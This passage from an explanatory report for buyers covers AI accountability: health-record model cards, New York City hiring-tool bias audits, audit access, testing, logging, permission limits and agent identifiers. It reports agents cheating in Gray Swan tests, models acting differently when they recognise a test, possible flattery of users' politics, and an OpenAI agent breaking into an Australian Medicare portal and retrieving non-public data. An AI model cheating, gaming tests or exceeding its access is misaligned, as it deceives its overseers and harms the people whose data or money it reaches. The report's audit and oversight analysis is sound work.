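Zava recommends the structure of the clause to private buyers but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. One advantage for a small firm is that a vendor that already prepares these notices for the government can send them to other customers at almost no extra cost, though vendors may not do so.

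### The hospital test

US health care is a good place to see what mandatory disclosure can do, because a federal rule requires it for AI tools and researchers have surveyed the buyers. The rule, HTI-1, came out in January 2024 and applies to companies whose electronic health record software has federal certification. Since January 1, 2025, any such company that supplies a predictive tool, such as one that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, has had to let users see 31 facts about it. People call this disclosure a model card, after the summaries that some developers publish about their models.

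The list is far more specific than the GovAI FactSheet. It includes the intended patients and users, situations in which nobody should use the tool, and whether the tool uses race, sex or age as an input. It also covers how well the training data represents different groups, how valid and fair the predictions were in tests, and how often the developer updates the tool. The developer has to state whether the tool is meant to inform a clinical decision, add to it or replace it.

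Several fields matter directly to a hospital's legal duties. Section 1557 requires a hospital to search for tools that use variables such as race, and a completed model card lets it check a tool for them in a minute. For some facts, such as tests by outsiders or results from the hospital's own patients, the software may mark the information "unavailable". Even that entry is useful, because a hospital that sees it next to outside testing knows it is relying on the vendor's own claims.

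The federal proposal to drop the model cards is part of a larger deregulation package, HTI-5. The final rule was due in August 2026, so before relying on the requirement, a hospital should check whether it still applies to its software company. Without the requirement, companies could still publish the cards voluntarily, but the FactSheets give some idea of what voluntary answers look like.

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, used a 2023 national survey covering 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of them used predictive models. Of those, 79% got models from the company that supplied their health records software, 61% had checked a model's accuracy using data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias using their own data.

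Of 100 typical hospitals, 65 would use predictive models, about 40 would have tested one for accuracy on their own data, and about 29 would have tested one for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run these checks if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures give little information about how good the checks were.

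The survey predates the model cards, so it can't establish whether they helped. It does suggest a reason to require them from the health record companies. A few companies supply most of the tools, so one good disclosure can reach hundreds of hospitals, including poor ones that have no data scientists and will never test the tools themselves.

Disclosure may not help hospitals that lack the staff to test a model, because they may also lack the staff to read a model card with 31 facts about it. Even a careful reader learns only how the tool did on the developer's patients. A hospital with older or sicker patients could get quite different results, so it would still need a local test. In the survey, less than half of the hospitals with such tools had run a local test for bias.

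### Five things worth asking for

The HTI-1 list and the failures of the FactSheet suggest that a buyer should ask for specific facts that affect its legal duties. Five such facts would cover much of what the deployers in earlier examples did not know.

| What the vendor should state | An example of a useful answer | A legal duty that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the system can take | "Can issue refunds and email customers. Cannot change prices." | Choosing competent people to oversee a high-risk system (EU AI Act, Article 26) |
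| Default settings | "An employee approves each refund. Administrators can switch this off." | Limits on fully automated decisions (General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22) |
| Underlying model | The developer, the name and the exact version | Recognizing that the product is an AI system at all (EU AI Act, Article 3) |
| Test results, with the data described | "Tested on 4,000 applications, half from women. Selection rates by sex attached." | Avoiding discrimination, or justifying a selection method (US employment law) |
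| Notice of changes | "From March 1, the product will also rank job applicants." | Meeting the duties that come with a new use (EU AI Act, Article 26) |

A vendor can supply the first three without revealing a trade secret or asking the model developer for anything. The list of actions should include everything the system's access allows it to do, even if the vendor never intended it. PocketOS lost its database because a token meant for web addresses could also delete data. With a plain list of the token's permissions, the company would have known about the risk.

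A buyer can compare its own settings with the disclosed defaults. Only the buyer can keep track of later changes, such as a support manager switching off approval. A buyer that knows the exact version of the model can also look up what others have found out about it, such as how often it cheated in Gray Swan's tests.

Test results are harder for a vendor to disclose, because it has to run the tests and may not like the outcome. To be useful, the results must include the size and makeup of the test data, the error rate for each relevant group, and the date and version tested. If a vendor leaves any of these out, the buyer has reason to suspect that it didn't run the tests or didn't like the results. The Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid rested partly on the company's failure to ask for such evidence. A buyer that asked and didn't get it would be in a better legal position than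 Rite Aid only if it then tested the product itself or decided not to use it.

The list omits training data because vendors often don't have the information, few buyers could interpret it, and for most of these duties the system's results matter more than their cause. But a hospital has to know whether a tool uses race as an input, and a company worried about copyright or privacy has good reason to ask where the data came from. Confirming that the vendor's answers are true is a separate problem that requires an independent check.

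Vendors should notify buyers before making a change, and should report improvements and new uses as well as faults. The notice also has to reach the right person. The helpdesk vendor disclosed its ranking feature in release notes, but nobody in the IT or legal department opened them. A contract could instead require the vendor to email whoever keeps the firm's compliance file, with the new use in the subject line.

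## What can audits and tests find out?

To decide whether to trust a vendor's test results, a buyer can rely on an outsider's audit of the system or run its own tests. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require outside audits of commercial hiring software, so it has the longest record of what such audits have found.

### One number and no pass mark

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgment about whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

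New York City's rules require the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each group, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023). The auditor divides the share of the group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest share selected. If a tool selects 20% of the men and 15% of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but not for age or disability.

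US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or any other pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it might still be breaking discrimination law.

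A ratio also means little without the number of applicants. Suppose the helpdesk firm's manager had applications from 20 men and 20 women, and the software picked four men and three women. The ratio is 0.75, but one more woman would have made it 1. With 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the same selection rates would mean 400 men and 300 women, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The city has set no standard for how much data is enough.

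### How a good ratio can mislead

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the bias audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months, 116 in total. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights, but the team has published its data and code so others can check the results.

The required calculation may not match how an employer uses the tool. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The two shares are equal, so their ratio is 1. But if the top 20 scores belong to 15 men and 5 women, an employer that interviews only those 20 applicants selects 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33.

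Missing data can distort the ratio too. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8, and also assesses 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected every one, it selected 40 of 150 women and the true ratio is 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio is 1.2. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8, which they acknowledge is a worst case. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The city forbids auditors to fill the gap by inferring anyone's sex or race.

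An auditor may also pool the records of several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the result if it contributed some data or has never used the tool before. The employers need not be hiring for similar jobs, so a bank could publish a good ratio that mostly describes how the tool ranks warehouse workers. In most cases, the researchers could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit.

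If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, and the city has set no requirements for that data. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are roughly equal for every group, whatever the tool does with real applicants, so this audit had almost no chance of finding bias.

At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* by Wright and colleagues (2024), found only nine such ratios among 386, or about 2%. These figures are compatible because the 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2% of ratios were low at random, about half of all reports that long would contain at least one. A single low ratio in a long report is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, especially when the group is small.

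### What silence on a website means

Wright and colleagues wanted to know how many employers were following the law. In late 2023, they had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, but only 11 employers had published both. The search would have missed any notice that an employer sends only after somebody applies, and most of the companies in the sample hire graduates of Cornell University.

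The researchers list seven reasons why their search might have found nothing for an employer, and they do not conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law. The table below gives the six reasons that could explain a missing audit report, plus one they do not list.

| Why no audit report turned up | What this would mean |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No breach |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Ignorance of the law |
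| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Compliance, an honest mistake or an excuse |
| It is still looking for an auditor | A breach if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and has chosen not to publish it | A deliberate breach |
| It published the report somewhere hard to find | Compliance, or a breach of the duty to post it conspicuously |
| It does not know that it uses such a tool (not on the researchers' list) | Unwitting noncompliance |

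When a report is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the employer has complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It happens because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, using facts that only they have. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

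As with the EU's limits on automated decisions, whether the law applies therefore depends on how much a manager relies on the software's ranking, not on which software the employer uses. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. A legal department that had never asked how its managers use the ranking might sincerely say this, and a firm that wanted to avoid an audit would say the same.

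An inspector could learn more than a student with a web browser by asking for records of how the managers chose. But those records might show only that the law covered the firm, and the inspector would also need emails or witnesses to find out whether anybody in charge had realized it. A law could make it easier to tell ignorance from evasion by requiring every employer that uses ranking software to state in writing why it considers itself exempt. An evasive employer would then have to give a false reason, though a firm that did not know it had ranking software would still file nothing.

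The law also gives employers a reason not to publish what they learn. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. A year of the maximum daily fine comes to $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits of all the tools in use would.

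### When the state checked the city's checks

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's report 2024-N-6 called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. The report covers July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

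Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published bias audits, since the city took their names from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The 17 potential violations concerned issues such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and the data. They are therefore evidence that a published audit can be defective and that an official can read it without noticing. They don't cover employers that published no audit. They are also only potential violations, and the city has declined to investigate them fully.

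The city relied mainly on complaints to find other offenders, and received very few. State auditors tested the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if the hotline had worked, few rejected applicants would have known to complain, because they rarely know that software made the choice.

In June 2025, the agency's head told the City Council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency could have asked the city's technology office for help but seldom did. After the state's report, it agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to look into why complaints are so rare or to set up a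 process for finding offenders without them. It said there was no evidence of widespread noncompliance, but there could hardly be any, given how the law works.

It is unclear how far the agency could search for offenders on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so, but Timko and Schmidt report that the state's auditors thought the agency was allowed to and rarely did. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The state's auditors have no such interest and read the law with enforcement in mind, so their view deserves more weight.

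Other lawmakers have been slow to copy the audit requirement. Connecticut's new law borrows from New York's, but from October 2027 it will require employers to notify applicants and employees rather than audit their tools, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### What different auditors can see

Local Law 144 requires auditors to measure only outcomes, so they need not look inside a tool. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain what an auditor gains from more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish three kinds of access: black-box testing, access to the model's internals, and access to information about how the company built and deployed it. The examples in the table apply their scheme to the helpdesk software.

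| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Try many cases and record failures | Submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex |
| The model's internals | Calculate which inputs are likely to cause a failure, study what the model represents, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities | Look for signs that the model infers an applicant's sex from the CV |
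| Documents and staff | Trace a fault to its cause and choose better tests | Find out whose past hiring decisions the vendor used for training |

A black-box test can prove that a fault exists, because one bad output is enough, but it cannot prove that there are no faults, because no one can try every input. Access to a model's internals can provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations in which it did not. An auditor who can read the model's internal activity could check whether the model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones at all, since a model that doesn't can hardly tailor its answers to their politics.

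Methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. An audit that uses them and finds no representation of an applicant's sex therefore does not prove that the model lacks one. Few buyers could arrange such an audit, because many vendors only rent out their models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least a black-box test, which provides evidence about the actual system, requires no knowledge of how the system works, and carries less risk than deeper access. Contrary to the paper's claim, the results are not guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, because some models behave differently when they recognize a test and a customer's settings can differ from the auditor's. The paper is still right that an audit needs such a test, since documents can describe a system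 that no longer exists.

Documents and staff are probably the source of information that ordinary buyers neglect most. Someone had to look at the settings to discover that Flock had opened one of Mountain View's license plate cameras to a nationwide search, because test photographs would not have revealed it.

AI companies object that deeper access could leak their models and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on the company's premises, sign the kind of confidentiality terms that financial auditors accept, or run their tests remotely without being able to copy the model. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. This answer is persuasive for the few companies that train leading models, but a small software vendor could not afford to host inspectors for each of its customers.

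Current proposals concentrate on the largest companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside experts assess the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. It calls for deep and secure access to information, ongoing checks that respond to changes in risk, and a scale of assurance levels so that readers can tell a light review from a thorough one. The scale would address the concern, also raised by Casper and colleagues, that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what the auditor could see.

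Audits of this kind would help the helpdesk firm only indirectly. The firm might learn that the company that trained the model tests its work carefully, but the audits would not cover the vendor's instructions to the model, the customer's settings or the manager's habit of inviting the top ten.

### How many tests does a buyer need?

A buyer with no access to internals or documents can still run the product and watch what happens. How many runs it needs depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share *p* of its runs. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the buyer needs enough runs to bring that figure down to 5%:

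n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Gray Swan put the cheating rate at 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The last column assumes that an employee needs five minutes to check each run.

| Share of runs with the fault | Runs needed | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | 36 | 3 hours |
| 4.1% | 72 | 6 hours |
| 0.8% | 373 | 31 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

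The less often an agent makes mistakes, the more tests it takes to find one. A firm that tests an agent with a 0.8% fault rate 100 times has a 45% chance of seeing no faults. If it then gives the agent 10,000 similar tasks a year, it should expect about 80 faults. Even 373 runs without a fault would not show that the agent is free of them, though a fault rate of 0.8% or more would probably have produced at least one.

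Even this modest conclusion depends on several assumptions. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions about the system.

The runs have to be independent. Suppose an agent always misbehaves in one of every 125 situations and never in the others, which also gives a rate of 0.8%. A tester who runs a single situation 373 times has the same 0.8% chance of finding the problem as one who runs it once. The tester needs 373 different situations, chosen at random from the ones that matter.

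The test cases also have to resemble the firm's own work. If only one ordinary task in a hundred offers a tempting shortcut, as in the earlier example, the firm would need to run about 37,000 ordinary tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing an agent cheat at least once, if it cheats on 0.8% of the tasks that offer a shortcut. Testing tempting situations on purpose takes far fewer tasks, but somebody has to think of those situations first.

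The person checking the runs must also recognize the fault. If they miss half of the faults, the firm needs about 750 runs instead of 373. The agent must also behave in the test as it does at work, but it may have less to misuse in a test account without access to real payments. Having it send 373 trial refunds to real customers is hardly a practical solution.

Testing for bias takes even more runs, because the tester has to compare two rates instead of waiting for a single failure. Suppose a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the firm would need roughly 900 men and 900 women. It needs fewer if it submits each invented CV twice, changing only the applicant's sex. But that method won't reveal that the tool penalizes career gaps, which are more common among women, unless the tester thinks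 to vary those too.

Despite these limits, a small test is often worth running. Six hours of checking with scenarios like Gray Swan's would probably expose an agent that cheats as often as Claude Fable 5.2 does in Gray Swan's own. A morning would usually be enough to expose an agent that misbehaves in more than half of the scenarios.

### Is it still the same model?

If the vendor switches to a cheaper model after the test, the firm can't use the 373 clean runs to judge the new one. Researchers have developed statistical tests that detect such a switch from the answers alone.

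A language model usually picks at random among several possible answers, so two different answers do not prove that they came from different models. But how often a model gives each answer stays stable. Suppose the original model, asked to name a city, answers "Paris" 60% of the time, and its replacement does so 40% of the time. Ten answers from each would not reliably reveal the difference, but a hundred from each probably would. A tester can combine small differences like this across many questions and check whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

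Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. With an average of ten answers per question, it typically caught about 77% of the altered models they tried it on. They then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Anyone can download these models, so the researchers could compare each service with the original. Eleven of the 31 gave detectably different answers. A service may compress a model to save money or run it with different software, so this doesn't prove that the eleven cheated their customers. But a customer who had assessed the original Llama model and then used one of these services would have been getting different answers from those of the model they assessed.

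Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well such tests work when a company tries to hide the substitution. Tests that used only the text of the answers did poorly against slightly compressed models and against companies that swapped the model for only some requests. If one request in ten goes to the substitute, the overall difference shrinks to a tenth, so the tester needs about a hundred times as many answers to detect it. Tests that also used the probabilities the model gives to each piece of text worked better, but many services do not reveal those.

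A deployer usually has no original model to compare with, because most commercial products run on models that nobody outside the developer can download. But it could save the product's answers to a fixed set of questions on the day of the review, then ask the same questions every month and compare the answers. This would detect a silent update without the vendor's help, but it would not establish that the deployer had been given the right model in the first place.

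The method would also raise many alarms about harmless changes, such as a new greeting, and could miss a change that affects only situations the saved questions don't cover. An alarm is best treated as a reason to repeat the tests that matter.

### Correcting a system from outside

If a buyer tests its system and finds that it treats groups differently, the buyer can complain to the vendor or stop using the product. If neither is practical, it can adjust the outputs, for example by setting a different cut-off score for each group. *Fairness Theatre* tested how well such adjustments work, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario.

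Colleges buy "early warning systems" that predict which new students will fail to finish their program, so that advisers can offer help. Researchers could not experiment on a vendor's model, so they trained a similar one on a college's records. They then treated it as closed and applied six published methods for correcting a model's predictions from outside. They measured the results on 42,138 records they had set aside.

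Two of the six methods widened a gap between groups. The uncorrected system predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones. As the researchers had set them up, both methods treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, so both methods raised their predictions even further. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students.

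A favorable prediction can hurt a student, because advisers don't call students who are predicted to succeed. Before that correction, the system missed 56% of the international students who went on to fail or leave, and afterwards it missed 77%.

When the researchers set the two methods to favor the group with the lower predictions instead, one narrowed the gap from 16 percentage points to about 9. The other changed nothing, because it was designed to correct predictions only for a minority group. A college that bought a correction method as a finished product might not find out which kind it had.

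A correction can improve an audit result while making the system worse. Another method aimed to give men and women who would succeed an equal chance of a correct prediction, and it nearly did. An auditor who calculated only New York's impact ratio from the predictions for men and women would have seen it improve from 0.88 to 0.95. But the method achieved this by predicting success for almost everybody, so the share of struggling women whom the system missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%.

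The exact percentages come from one college and a substitute model, so they do not describe any vendor's product. The researchers also chose how to set up each method, and a different team might have avoided the mistake about group size. But any buyer who sees only scores still has to guess which group needs help and cannot remove the cause of the gap. In hiring, US law mostly rules out correcting the scores anyway, because the Civil Rights Act bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

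### Who pays, and who gets to see the result

In New York, the employer or vendor chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. City rules disqualify anyone who helped develop or distribute the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the city does not approve auditors, and an auditor known for unfavorable findings may struggle to find clients. Gerchick and colleagues found that three firms produced more than half of the audit reports. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

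This may be because the auditor was lenient or because clients with failing tools kept the reports to themselves. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, and both are possible because the client controls the process. Wright and colleagues cite studies of pollution control in which researchers caught outside auditors reporting false data. *Frontier AI Auditing* also discusses the risks of having the audited company pay the auditor, along with alternatives.

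If buyers paid the auditor instead, the auditor would have less reason to please the vendor, but each buyer would pay to answer much the same question. Suppose 200 firms use the same refund agent and each spends 31 hours checking 373 runs. Together they spend about 6,200 hours, and none learns what the others found. If they shared one test, they could use the same total hours to look for much rarer faults, or check 373 runs between them in a few minutes per firm.

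A vendor can commission one audit for all its customers, as New York's rules allow. This is cheap and gives small businesses access to an audit they couldn't afford alone, but it also lets the vendor control which data the auditor sees. An association of buyers would be more independent. The GovAI Coalition already publishes vendors' answers to its questionnaire, and its members could add their own test results if their contracts allow it. Security companies can also publish test results for widely used models, as Gray Swan does, though companies that sell testing have a financial incentive to find problems.

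A shared audit works best for what all the buyers have in common, such as the model, the vendor's instructions and the default settings. It works badly for a hiring tool if one employer interviews the top 5% and another the top half. New York's pooled audits blur this difference. An auditor could pool the testing but calculate the ratio separately at each employer's own cut-off, which would take little extra work once the data was in one place. Each employer would still have to tell the auditor its cut-off and whether its managers stick to it.

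## What can an organization see once the system is running?

An auditor can't tell in advance whether managers will stick to a hiring tool's cut-off score, because the managers haven't made any decisions yet. Agents raise the same difficulty more often because, as Reed and colleagues point out, they choose their own way of reaching a goal. A refund agent told to settle a complaint may check one order or read the customer's whole history, and the shop can find out which only if something records the agent's actions.

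### What a log has to contain

A log is a record that software writes automatically as it works. Suppose a customer complains in March that the shop's agent refused a refund on December 14. To reconstruct the decision, the shop needs roughly the following.

| What the log records | Example | What the shop could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and trigger | 2:10 a.m., an incoming email | Whether anyone was at work |
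| Material the agent read | The email, the order, a note the agent had stored in October | Whether it relied on something wrong or irrelevant |
| Version and settings | Exact model, instructions, approval switched off | Whether an employee was supposed to check the refusal |
| Each action and its result | Searched orders, sent refusal | What the agent did before it replied |
| Account used | The agent's own account | Whether the agent or an employee acted |
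| Approval | None | Whether a person made the decision |

Many systems save only the conversation, which would show the refusal but almost nothing else in the table. The list of what the agent read is better evidence of why it refused than its explanation is. If the agent never opened the order, nothing in the order can have been the reason it refused.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and must help both provider and deployer monitor the system. The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems,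 such as recruitment tools, have to work out for themselves what is relevant. A log without the model version would be hard to defend, because a new model may well be a substantial modification.

Deployers must keep these logs for at least six months under Article 26, but only if the logs are under their control. Article 19 gives providers the same duty with the same limit. When the vendor hosts the software, the logs usually sit on the vendor's servers, so a deployer could comply with Article 26 while holding no logs. Article 26 gives the deployer no explicit right to a copy, so the deployer should get that right written into the contract. The refund agent isn't high-risk, so its shop depends entirely on the contract.

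A vendor may also lose the records. In November 2025, OpenAI split a large internal service into smaller ones and left out a setting that one of them needed to publish audit logs for business customers. According to OpenAI's incident report (2026), the company had no alarm for a fall in the number of log entries, and a separate fault had disrupted its other monitoring. It discovered the loss in February 2026, after a customer reported it. The missing entries covered events such as creating an access key, adding a user or changing a usage limit. OpenAI could rebuild some of them but not the field that identified who had made each change, so a compliance officer might never find out who gave an agent a new key that winter.

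OpenAI advised affected customers to consult their own records, which is also useful before a failure. The shop's payment service, mail server and order database each record the commands they receive, whoever hosts the agent. If the vendor's log lists 400 refunds for a week and the payment service lists 412, the shop knows from comparing the two records, but could not know from either alone, that something is wrong with the log or the agent.

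### A list of what the agent can do

A log only shows what an agent has already done, so the deployer also needs a list of the agent's possible actions to know which legal duties it could trigger. Nannini and colleagues call making this list the provider's basic compliance task. They argue that the laws that apply depend on the field the agent works in, the kinds of outside action it takes and whose rights are affected. The agent's internal design matters much less, because most agents share the same one.

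Their survey of common agents lists what a customer service agent typically does and which laws apply as a result. The following inventory for the EU shop's refund agent builds on that list and adds some duties from general consumer and data protection law.

| Action | Systems and data | People affected | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions in a chat | Chat service, help pages | Customer | The provider must design the agent so that customers know it is AI, unless that is obvious (AI Act, Article 50) |
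| Looks up past orders | Customer database | Customer, anyone who received a gift | Use only the data needed, on a lawful basis (GDPR, Articles 5 and 6) |
| Sends the case to the vendor's model | Vendor's servers | The same people | A data processing contract, plus safeguards if the data leaves the EU (GDPR, Article 28 and Chapter V) |
| Pays a refund | Payment service | Customer | Repay customers who withdraw from an online purchase, normally within 14 days (Consumer Rights Directive) |
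| Refuses a refund | Order database, email | Customer | Limits on fully automated decisions, if the effect is serious enough (GDPR, Article 22) |
| Adds a special offer to an email | Email service | Customer | Rules on marketing messages (ePrivacy Directive) |
| Books a callback | Ticket system, staff calendar | Customer, employee | Data protection duties toward the employee as well (GDPR, Articles 5 and 6) |

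The third action happens in every case, but it is easy to leave out because nobody asks the agent to do it. The special offer could begin when someone in marketing who doesn't know about the ePrivacy Directive adds one sentence to the agent's instructions. Letting the agent decide which customers may pay in installments would be a larger change. If that amounts to assessing their creditworthiness, the agent becomes a high-risk system, and the shop has many more duties than this table lists.

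An organization-wide AI inventory would hold one line for this agent, whereas this table has a row for each of its tools. The approach works well here because the agent has only a handful of tools with clear functions. It works much less well for an agent that can browse any website or write and run its own programs, because a single row such as "uses the web" would cover actions that could trigger almost any duty.

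### When the agent drifts

An inventory also provides little information about how an agent's choices shift over time. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the AI Act. This is because the Act requires the provider to assess a system before selling it, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. To know whether drift amounts to a substantial modification, the provider must be able to compare the agent's present behavior with the behavior it assessed. A provider that can't do so cannot show that its assessment still holds.

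The reasoning is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on what counts as "untraceable". An agent that ranks job applicants might keep notes on past hires. If the provider saves dated copies of those notes, it can run 100 old applications with January's notes and again with June's. If 12 applicants move in or out of the top group, and deleting a single note reverses 11 of those changes, the provider has traced most of the drift to its source without understanding the model's inner workings. The Act also allows for systems that keep learning, since changes planned in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

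How much tracing the technical standards will require is also uncertain. Most of the drafts were confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote, so they inferred from the Act's text what any standard would have to cover. The final standards may require less. Their conclusion is convincing for an agent whose provider keeps no history of its notes, instructions and model versions, but not for every agent that adapts.

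### Limits the model can't change

A deployer can avoid some of these uncertainties by restricting what the agent can reach. Nannini and colleagues recommend minimizing an agent's privileges through controls outside the generative model. In practice, ordinary software checks each request the model makes to other systems against fixed rules. For example, a payment service can reject any refund above 100 euros from the agent's account, even if the model ignores its instructions.

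The shop might set these rules:

- The agent can refund up to 100 euros per order, and only to the original payment method.
- Its refunds can't exceed 15,000 euros a day in total.
- It can open only the records of the customer whose case it is handling.
- It can email only the address on the order.

If the payment service enforces the first two rules correctly, the agent can't pay out more than 15,000 euros in a day, whichever model it runs on and however the model has changed. Requests the software rejects are also worth logging, because an agent that has tried forty times to open the payroll is a cause for concern even though it never got in.

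Someone has to check the permissions in combination. It is reasonable to let this agent read customer records and send email, but without the last two rules, the two permissions together would let it send the whole customer list to a stranger. The permissions must also do what the deployer thinks they do, which was not true of the token that PocketOS stored. Tight limits cost money because employees have to handle the requests that exceed them. If one request in twenty exceeds 100 euros, employees have to handle 15 of the shop's 300 daily requests.

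Even with all four rules in place, the agent can wrongly refuse every refund request it receives.

### Whose agent is it?

Sometimes an outsider notices a problem before the deployer does, but can't tell whom to contact. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI posted pages on a German wiki, and its moderators began deleting the pages in June. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers who investigated had found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki linked to known OpenAI addresses. They inferred that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI later confirmed the incident. The moderators should have been able to learn whose agents these were without such an investigation.

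*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a remedy. Each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, would carry its own identifier, much as each aircraft has its own registration. Anyone dealing with the agent could use the identifier to look up details such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. If the shop's agent sent a supplier the same order 200 times, the supplier could block that instance and call the shop, which might otherwise not discover the problem until the goods arrived.

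An identifier alone would be easy to copy, so the scheme would need something like a digital signature to show that the deployer issued it. People who use agents to commit fraud would leave the identifier out. This seriously limits the scheme's use in preventing crime, but it matters less for unwitting noncompliance, where the deployer has no wish to hide and would benefit from a warning. Websites could also encourage honest deployers to take part by giving identified agents better access.

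An identifier that stayed the same everywhere would threaten privacy by letting websites follow a person's agent around the internet. Issuing a new one for each session reduces that risk, as long as outsiders can't link the sessions. A related paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024), also covers activity logs and real-time monitoring, and warns that such measures could concentrate power in the companies that run them.

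### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent itself, and its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in internal training and evaluation. The case therefore shows how long the news took to spread when the company running the system was also the one with the best view of it.

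The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a fairly exact timeline in Australian time, based on documents that the government later tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
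| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
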